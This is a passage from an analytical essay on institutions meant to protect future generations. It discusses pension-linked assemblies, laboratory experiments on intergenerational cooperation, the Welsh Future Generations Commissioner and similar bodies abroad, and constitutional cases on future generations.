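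A known end date would also be a problem. The last assembly would have no successor to please, so it might judge the one before it unfairly. That earlier assembly would then gain nothing by doing its job well, and the same would be true of each assembly before it, back to the first. John suggests either choosing final judges whom everyone trusts to be fair, as people trust juries, or having no planned end.

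### What the chain rewards

Under Siegmann's condition, a chain of honest assemblies is possible, but so are other outcomes, because each assembly gains by doing whatever it expects its successors to reward. John recognises that a corrupt line of assemblies could give every predecessor a full pension whatever it had done.

He expects members to act honestly, for three reasons. People usually follow the mandate of their office, the rules would tell members to reward long-term policy, and parliament would abolish an openly corrupt assembly, so its members would lose their pensions. The threat of abolition is a useful check on obvious corruption, but the voters and politicians who would carry it out belong to the present generation, and they might be just as quick to abolish an assembly that asked them for large sacrifices.

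Honest assemblies could also share a mistaken belief. If every assembly believed that risky virus research saves more lives than it endangers, each would reward the previous one for supporting it. The chain directly rewards agreement with successors, but it rewards long-run results only if successors can see those results and judge the decisions by them.

Future judges can often assess decisions about slow and visible problems. An assembly in 2060 would know whether groundwater had run low or public debt had grown. The pathogen bill is much harder to judge. Even if the estimate of 0.1% a year is right, there is a 97% chance that no laboratory will have caused a pandemic by 2060. If none has, judges who looked only at results would probably reward members for taking the gamble. If the risk were really 0.01% a year, the chance of 30 safe years would be 99.7%, so a clean record would be very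 weak evidence of which estimate was right.

The alternative is to judge a decision by the information available at the time. John proposes that independent archivists record each assembly's deliberations, which would help judges penalise members who had ignored a good warning, even if no accident followed. This is the better rule for rare disasters, but it makes the pension depend almost entirely on the successors' opinion.

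To last a thousand years, the chain would also need about 33 links of 30 years each to hold. If each link has a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 3% chance, and even at 99% per link it has only a 72% chance. John thinks the scheme might make policymakers look a hundred to a thousand years ahead, but very probably not a million.

### If nobody is left to pay

Taking away a pension cannot work as a punishment for causing extinction. If a laboratory accident killed everyone in 2050, the members who had supported the bill in 2030 would lose their lives along with their pensions. A member who isn't moved by the risk to her own life and her children's is unlikely to change her vote for a bonus.

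Human extinction after 2060 would come too late to affect the 2030 assembly's pensions. Only the chain of audits could give that assembly's members a financial reason to prevent it, and the chain gets weaker as the danger grows. If people in 2090 expected humanity to end by 2120, they would expect no audit and would have no financial reason to judge the 2060 assembly fairly. At Ord's estimate of one in six per century, this effect is small, since humanity would have about a 95% chance of surviving each 30-year interval between audits.

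Other existential catastrophes would distort the pensions instead of cancelling them. For example, the rulers of a permanent tyranny could use the pensions to reward the people who helped them take power. John suggests that governments arrange for separate auditors to pay the pensions if parliament abolishes the assembly, but after a collapse there might be no government left to pay the pensions.

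The scheme therefore suits problems that build up gradually better than it suits extinction. John himself calls for further work on incentives aimed specifically at permanent, civilisation-ending catastrophes. Part of the pension could depend on smaller accidents, such as infections among laboratory staff, which happen often enough to give some feedback within a few years. However, laboratories would then have a reason to hide them.

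Some experimental evidence supports giving people a personal stake. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave players a 50% chance of receiving in the next round the resource they had left behind. This made them leave more, except when they also heard recordings of people chatting. However, the players could get back the resource itself, while members of an assembly would get only their successors' verdict.

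### Gardiner's global convention

If one country's chamber blocked the pathogen bill, the same laboratories might open abroad, and a pandemic that started there would spread everywhere. National bodies cannot solve this problem by themselves. In 2014, Gardiner called for a global constitutional convention on future generations, arguing that existing institutions neglect them. The convention would discuss what institutions the world needs and recommend some, but it would not govern anyone.

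The convention could do nothing about a bill already before one parliament. It might propose an international body to inspect and license dangerous laboratories everywhere, but that body would have power only over countries that agreed to it. The delegates would also be living people, with the usual reasons to favour the present. But the convention would have to succeed only once, perhaps in the months after a frightening accident, whereas a national assembly has to resist short-term pressure every year.

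People's concern for the future may also be limited to their own country. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. People made more sustainable choices when the later beneficiaries belonged to their own group, and more selfish choices when the beneficiaries belonged to another group. The second experiment defined the groups by nationality, using Japan and China. A national assembly for the future might therefore protect its own country's descendants while allowing risks to those of other countries.

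### Interests, capture and missing feedback

Public choice theory assumes that officials and voters pursue their own interests in politics, much as people do in markets. On this view, the staff of a body for future generations would also look after their own salaries, careers and friends. Such a body may be easier to capture than an agency that serves living people, because future generations can't complain if it serves someone else.

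Riedel asked how vested interests would try to capture the research institutes, and why government should run them when it could fund universities instead. John answered that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb, and that they need a few sources that politicians of all parties trust. He thinks an institute inside government is better placed to become one. To prevent capture, he would have the researchers chosen by professional associations or by lot, and replaced often.

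Professional associations have interests too. If an association of virologists chose the experts who assessed the pathogen bill, many of those experts might hope to work in the new laboratories. Choosing experts by lot from several disciplines would be safer. Replacing them often makes bribery harder, but it also leaves inexperienced members dependent on permanent staff, who are not chosen by lot.

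Riedel also asked what would make a citizens' assembly benefit future people, beyond an instruction to do so. John conceded that the original proposal has no strong mechanism for this. It relies on the concern that most people already have for the future, and removes the elections, donors and party conflicts that usually get in the way. That is a reasonable defence of an advisory body, but a weaker one of a chamber with a veto, which could do a lot of damage if its members cared about something else.

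Well-meaning officials can also be wrong for a long time without finding out. According to Patel, experts in the 1970s commonly believed that oil production would peak by the 1990s. He argues that a government institute for the long term would have recommended stockpiling foreign oil, which would have made heating and transport unaffordable for the poorest people. He also objects to treating reliance on past experience as a cognitive bias, because people who trusted that humanity would find ways to feed itself were right. Another participant replied that they had been lucky that new varieties of wheat and rice arrived just in time.

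Shortages of oil or food raise prices, which gives people time to adapt and a reason to look for alternatives, but extinction would come without that signal. Patel's example is still a good reason to limit a research institute to publishing and to require its forecasts to be precise enough for others to check.

John also answers doubts like Jensen's "Münchhausen problem", the worry that voters who neglect the future will not set up a good body to protect it. He points out that people often vote for rules that demand more of them than they would do voluntarily. Many support higher taxes to help the poor without donating the same amount themselves, or support a ban on eggs from caged hens while still buying those eggs. They may accept a sacrifice if everyone else has to make it too.

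None of this shows how much the reforms would achieve. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written to guide donors, is sympathetic to the idea but expresses uncertainty about how far the causes usually cited drive short-termism, how much short-termism harms the long-run future, and how policy would change if reforms weakened those causes.

### Experiments with successive groups

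Some parts of these designs are simple enough to test. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studied whether people leave enough for those who come after them. Groups of five online players shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20, worth about $1. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance of another.

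When players decided individually, 68% took their fair share of ten units or fewer. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none was left by the fourth. In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived for as long as the games lasted.

Voting helps partly because it requires only a majority to cooperate. If each player has a 68% chance of cooperating, all five do so only 15% of the time, but at least three do so 81% of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, probably because nobody had to fear making a sacrifice while others took the maximum. This supports John's point about taxes and eggs.

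Voting worked only when it bound everyone. In a further test, three players were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. In simulations of 15 successive groups based on the players' actual decisions, only 1.5% of the pools survived under this partial voting, compared with 84% under full voting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A treaty on pathogen research would have the same weakness if some countries refused to join.

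Real dangers seldom have a known limit. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) told some players only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. Groups that voted kept the pool going 85% of the time when the limit was uncertain and 88% when it was known. Without voting, the figures were 23% and 17%. The paper cites earlier research in which elected representatives cooperated less, so these results may not carry over from direct votes to parliaments.

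### Speaking for the future

In Hauser's game, nobody spoke for later groups. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a spokesperson for them would change what groups chose, using 180 Japanese students in 12 chains. Each chain had five successive groups of three. The first group could share either 3,600 or 2,700 yen, and whenever a group took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group. A chain would earn 9,000 yen in total if every group took the larger, selfish option, and 13,500 yen if every group took the smaller, sustainable one.

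In seven of the chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although her pay still came from the present group's share. These groups chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% in the five chains without a spokesperson. The other two members also spoke more favourably about the sustainable option. The effect was greatest in groups with fewer generous people.

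The samples are small, at 21 of 35 decisions against 7 of 25, and groups in the same chain could see what earlier groups had chosen. The students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Still, the spokesperson had no veto or extra vote, so the result gives some support for advisory bodies.

Researchers in Japan have since developed the idea into a method called "future design". *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes the first attempt to use it in a town's public deliberations. In another version, people imagine themselves in the next generation, make requests of the present one, and then return to the present to decide. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, participants who used this version were 15.8% more likely to choose the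 sustainable option.

Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, tested the method on a real political question in Taiwan, collecting 950 valid responses. They asked a random half of the participants to take the role of future people. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%, though the participants did not have to pay the tax. Kuo and colleagues also report that the method worked in rural areas of Bangladesh but had little effect in cities there, and that in another study it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

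### What a game can show about extinction

*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* provides the closest laboratory analogue to extinction. Three players each received €10 and decided how much to pay into a group account that did not benefit their own group. If they paid in less than €15 altogether, the experiment ended at once and all later groups earned nothing. As with extinction, no later group could reverse the failure.

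But the later players existed whatever happened and could lose only money, so the game cannot show how much people care whether anyone is born at all. The players' own lives were not at stake either. Experiments like these measure generosity towards successors, which is only one of the reasons to prevent a catastrophe.

The experiments also make the danger far more certain than it usually is. A group that contributed too little ended the game every time, while the laboratories in the pathogen bill would cause a pandemic about once in a thousand years. With those odds, an experiment would need about a thousand rounds before one disaster could be expected, and nearly all the players would see reckless choices lead to no disaster.

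## What existing bodies for future generations have done

Israel, Hungary, Finland and Wales have each given an official body the job of looking after future generations. Israel has since closed its body, and Hungary has taken away most of its body's powers. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, compare these four with similar bodies in Scotland and Singapore. They conclude that politicians tend to reject a body that gets too much power too early. (This is Natalie Jones. The Jones who modelled spending on AI safety is the economist Charles Jones.)

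| Body | Strongest power | Scope | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Effective veto over bills | 12 policy areas | Parliament appointed no new commissioner in 2006 |
| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Going to court, and demanding a halt to damage | The right to a healthy environment | A new constitution merged it with other offices |
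| Finland's Committee for the Future (1993) | Advice | Whatever it chooses | Still active |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2016) | Formal reviews that public bodies must answer | Sustainable development | Still active, but ministers have promised to review the Act |

### Israel, Hungary and Finland

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, gave its commissioner the right to comment on bills that concerned future generations and to propose bills of his own. He also had what Jones and colleagues call an effective veto. But the Commission had only a five-year mandate, and nobody replaced the first commissioner when his term ended. Members of the Knesset gave cost as a reason, and some felt that the Commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work". Jones and colleagues give no example of a bill that the Commission stopped, so members may have objected more to the power itself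 than to any use of it.

Hungary's commissioner for future generations protected the constitutional right to a healthy environment, a narrower job than the title suggests. The commissioner had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or conservation law who had not belonged to a political party in the previous four years. The commissioner investigated citizens' complaints and often went to court. The office handled more than 200 substantive cases a year and won many of them. It could also call for an end to activities that damaged the environment, with police backing.

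This is the clearest record of results among the four bodies. But the complaints took up a great deal of the office's time and money, and they came from living people about problems they could already see.

In 2011 the new Fidesz government adopted a constitution that merged Hungary's four parliamentary commissioners into one. A deputy kept responsibility for future generations, with far fewer powers and much less money.

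Finland's committee has 17 members of parliament, allocated to parties in proportion to their seats. Every four years the prime minister commissions a report on the country's future, and the committee responds to it. The committee also studies the effects of new technology. It cannot block a bill or act on a complaint. Governments have tended to adopt its responses, which Jones and colleagues count as a sign of influence. This is weak evidence, because the governing parties also sit on the committee and may recommend what ministers already want.

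### What Welsh law requires

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires most of the Welsh public sector to set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal one. Public bodies must also take account of five "ways of working", which include thinking about the long term and preventing problems. The Act created a commissioner to oversee these duties. They now apply to 55 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, councils and health boards, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026).

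These duties are mostly procedural. A council must consider the long term, but it does not have to put it first. The legal scholar Caer Smyth thinks a court could review whether a public body had taken the five ways of working into account, though procedural duties like this one can leave a court little to review. Her evidence appears in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a ten-year review of the Act by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Several organisations told the committee that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision. Campaigners had tried and failed to use it against planning permission for fast-food outlets.

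The commissioner can advise public bodies, carry out research and, under section 20 of the Act, formally review how a body is applying the Act. Under section 22, a public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation from a formal review unless it has good reason not to, or decides to deal with the problem in another way. The commissioner can therefore make a public body explain itself but cannot force it to follow his recommendations. Jones and colleagues overstate his power by listing them as binding.

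The commissioner's budget also limits him. Professor Calvin Jones told the committee that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000. Accounting rules also prevent the commissioner from building up reserves for formal reviews, which the committee called unacceptable. The First Minister appoints the commissioner, whose work includes checking on the Welsh Government. The committee wants ministers to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner instead, in time for the next appointment.

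### What the Welsh Act has changed

Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, made 50 recommendations in 2025. *Cymru Can* (2026), his briefing for the new government, reports that 50 public bodies had replied by July 2026. By his office's own count, 22% of the recommendations had been adopted, 30% accepted, and many more accepted "in principle". All the local partnerships of public services were working on climate risk assessments, up from about half before the recommendations. Another 32 bodies had agreed to work out how much they spend on prevention, though the office had started this with only five.

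Some replies made no commitment. Walker had recommended a single framework for using land and sea, to balance nature, food, housing and infrastructure, and the Welsh Government (2026) marked this as "Considering for the Future".

The Auditor General for Wales, who is independent of ministers, was more critical. In an April 2025 report quoted by the committee, he found that the Act influenced planning and daily decisions but "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. His remit under the Act is limited to how public bodies set their objectives and what steps they take to meet them. He has asked for a wider remit so that he can examine how they are carrying out the Act as a whole.

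The committee reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. It found good practice in some places, slow progress overall and little public awareness of the Act. Climate Cymru, a campaign network, complained of "tick-box exercises". The Vale of Glamorgan's council said that preparing the local assessment and plan takes up nearly half of each five-year planning cycle. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals.

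Nobody can say how much of this is the Act's fault, or how much worse things would have been without it. The pandemic, Brexit and the rising cost of living all pulled public bodies towards immediate problems during the same decade, and there is no closely matched country without the Act to compare with Wales. The Auditor General told the committee that judging the Act's value for money would be difficult, if not impossible.

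Witnesses disagreed about whether tougher enforcement would help. Critics complained that the Act lacks strong enforcement powers. NHS bodies and some others preferred encouragement, because they feared that the threat of legal action would make organisations concentrate on compliance. The committee recommended that ministers strengthen accountability and consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. Such challenges would probably help less than their supporters hope while the duties remain procedural, because a council that lost in court could repeat the process properly and reach the same decision.

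### The M4 relief road

The best-known decision linked to the Act came in June 2019, when the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected an M4 relief road around Newport that would have cost an estimated £1.6 billion. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time, had objected to the road as a short-term solution that did not fit the Act, and she welcomed the decision (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019).

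Drakeford's decision to cancel the M4 relief road was bold. The government had already spent at least £44 million on the project, and a public inquiry had called the case for it "compelling", according to Transport Operator's *Most road projects in Wales axed* (2023). It is less clear how much the Act influenced the decision. Nation.Cymru's *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road 'off the table'* gives his reasons as rising costs and damage to the Gwent Levels, an area of wetland. Both would have counted against the road even without the Act. The Act and the commissioner gave him a further argument and some public support, which may have mattered in a close decision.

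Welsh ministers went further in 2023, keeping only 15 of 55 road projects after a year-long review. The projects they dropped included a third bridge across the Menai Strait.

Plaid Cymru replaced Labour in government after the 2026 election and reopened both decisions. In June, ministers ruled out the original M4 route. On the morning of 6 October, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). That afternoon they announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport and restarted planning for the Menai crossing (Nation.Cymru, 2026, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*). The BBC reported that the options around Newport could include a new motorway (quoted in Ames, 2026, *In search of the least best solution*). Two weeks later, Mansfield (2026) reported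 in *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road* that Labour, which had cancelled the relief road, was supporting one again.

The road may never be built, but the commissioner could only object when ministers reopened the question, and the earlier decision gave later governments no reason to treat the matter as closed. Opponents of a road, like supporters of a ban on a dangerous technology, have to win every time the question is raised, because losing once is enough to let the road be built or the ban be lifted.

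### Do strong bodies die and weak ones last?

The four main cases fit the claim that governments abolish strong bodies and leave weak ones alone. The two strongest bodies, in Israel and Hungary, were the two that failed. But there are only four cases, and if two of the bodies had failed for reasons unrelated to their powers, there would still be a one in six chance that they were the two strongest.

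Jones and colleagues add two bodies that only advise: Scotland's Futures Forum (founded in 2005) and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures (founded in 2009). Both were still running when Jones and colleagues wrote. That makes two failures among six bodies, which lowers the chance of the same coincidence to one in 15.

However, some weak bodies have also disappeared. The British government closed its Sustainable Development Commission in 2010, although it could only give advice, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Counting these two, four of the eight bodies failed. If strength made no difference, there would be about a one in five chance that both strong bodies were among the four. Even these odds mean little, because the eight bodies weren't drawn at random from a full list. The evidence that strong powers lead to a body's closure is thin.

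The circumstances in each country offer other explanations:

- Israel's commission needed a new appointment to continue, so the Knesset could end it by doing nothing.
- Hungary's new government had enough seats to replace the constitution, and it merged four commissioners at once. It may have wanted fewer independent watchdogs of any kind.
- Finland had a long tradition of research on the future before 1993, and all parties supported the committee. Its members are also the people who would have to vote to abolish it.
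- Singapore has had the same governing party since before the centre existed.

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act did not face a change of governing party in its first ten years, because Labour led every Welsh government until 2026. Jones and colleagues find that bodies for future generations usually face a challenge within about one election cycle, and Hungary's lost its powers soon after a new party took over. The Welsh commissioner's survival is therefore weaker evidence of the office's durability than it seems. Plaid Cymru has promised to review the Act and to work with the commissioner on it, a friendlier start than Hungary's commissioner had.

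Jones and colleagues argue that bodies strong enough to protect future people seem unable to survive, and that the surviving ones seem too weak to protect anyone. They recommend starting with modest powers and building support across parties. If the Senedd gives the Welsh commissioner the right to go to court, that will help test whether a body that began weak can safely become stronger.

### Whether any of them deals with existential risk

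None of these bodies has made existential risk a main part of its work. The closest example Jones and colleagues found was in the notes to the Israeli law, which mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering and other new technologies. Singapore's centre has methods for spotting unlikely events with very large effects, which could include existential catastrophes. Jones and colleagues saw no sign that anyone in Wales was considering global catastrophic or existential risks, but they were writing when the commissioner's office was new.

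The current Welsh work programme looks much the same. The main chapters of the 2025–26 annual report cover climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and the economy, with food and AI as special topics. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) is titled Project Ynni, from the Welsh word for energy. In a statement to the new government, *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*, Commissioner Walker warned of future crises in food, energy, nature and public health.

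The Act's seven goals describe the Wales that people want by 2050, a shorter horizon than the hundred years in that title. The annual report opens with a message from "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050. She would be born in about 2040, when most people in Wales today can expect to still be alive. She thanks today's officials for clean air and for taking difficult decisions. The office wrote the message itself, which is a good example of Campos's worry that a spokesperson can attribute any opinion to people who cannot answer back.

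AI was already one of Commissioner Walker's special topics when, in November 2026, he called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until the country had national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). He treated the data centres as a planning issue. In December a countryside charity backed him, calling for approvals to wait until someone had assessed the centres' combined effect on the environment (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

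According to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*, a planned AI zone in South Wales could use more than one gigawatt by the early 2030s, equal to 13% of the country's total electricity capacity in 2024. Across the United Kingdom, data centres could produce between 0.9% and 3.4% of greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 to 2035. These concerns are about electricity, land and emissions. The commissioner cannot order a pause, and a pause in Wales would do little to reduce the danger from advanced AI, because developers could build the same data centres elsewhere.

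This is partly because Wales does not control defence or foreign policy, so its commissioner can do little about nuclear war. He could do more about pandemics, since the Welsh Government runs the health service and public health is already one of his priorities.

Offices with a mandate to protect "future generations" also tend to focus on problems that living people already complain about, such as polluted rivers and poor health. Charities, councils and patients bring them these problems, while hardly anyone raises the risk of extinction. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that the law setting up any new body explicitly require it to consider existential risks from technology. That seems right, though this requirement would achieve little without staff who understood the risks.

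### The United Nations and the European Union

Existential risks cross borders, but international bodies for future generations have even less power than national ones. In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. They promised to take the needs and interests of future people into account, and to make more use of science and long-range planning.

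The Declaration has no legal force and set up no agency. Member states only took note of a proposal for a special envoy for future generations. The General Assembly is due to review progress at a high-level meeting in its 2028–29 session.

The Pact contains a warning about "catastrophic and existential risks", which the Welsh Act does not. The most concrete bodies to come out of the summit so far deal with AI. In August 2025, following another annex, the Global Digital Compact, the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These could give governments better information but have no power to stop a dangerous project.

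Since December 2024 Glenn Micallef, a member of the European Commission, has been responsible for intergenerational fairness, along with youth, culture and sport. His instructions include drawing up a strategy, which would guide the Commission's own proposals but not bind member states. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, sees the subject rising on the EU's agenda. The portfolio covers both young people and people not yet born, whose claims differ. Fairer pensions and housing would help people who are now 20, who can already vote for them, but would do little for people born in 2150.

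### Constitutions and courts

Constitutional clauses can have more force than declarations because courts in many countries can strike down laws that conflict with them. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found that 81 of 196 constitutions mentioned future generations in 2021. Many of these mentions are in preambles or general statements of aims, which people usually cannot enforce in court.

Germany's constitution has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life since 1994, partly out of responsibility towards future generations. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it allowed such high emissions before 2030 that the cuts needed afterwards could severely restrict people's freedom. Parliament responded by moving the target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

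The German case is probably the strongest example of a court making a government look further ahead. The court relied mainly on the future freedom of the people who had brought the case, some of whom were young. It held that people not yet born do not have basic rights of their own, although the state has a general duty to protect the conditions they will need. Shulman and Thornley's argument for preventing catastrophes also rests mainly on the interests of living people.

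Norway's constitution also protects the environment for future generations, but its courts have been more cautious. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld licences to search for oil in the Barents Sea. It held that judges could overrule parliament on such a question only if parliament had grossly neglected its duties.

The Hungarian constitution that merged the commissioners also requires the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court used this clause to strike down a bill that would have let people drill certain wells without a permit, so the clause kept some force after the office with the strongest powers had gone. It worked for groundwater, where judges could see who was taking the water, but a court would find it much harder to rule on a laboratory with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year.

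The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations go further than most constitutions. A group of human rights experts adopted them in February 2023, arguing that human rights law has never been limited to people now alive and that states already have duties to future people. Because the Principles are not a treaty, states do not have to obey them, but a judge may cite them as expert opinion.

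They would also offer limited protection against extinction even if states accepted them, because the experts define future generations as those who "do not yet exist but will exist". This definition excludes everyone who would never be born because of extinction.
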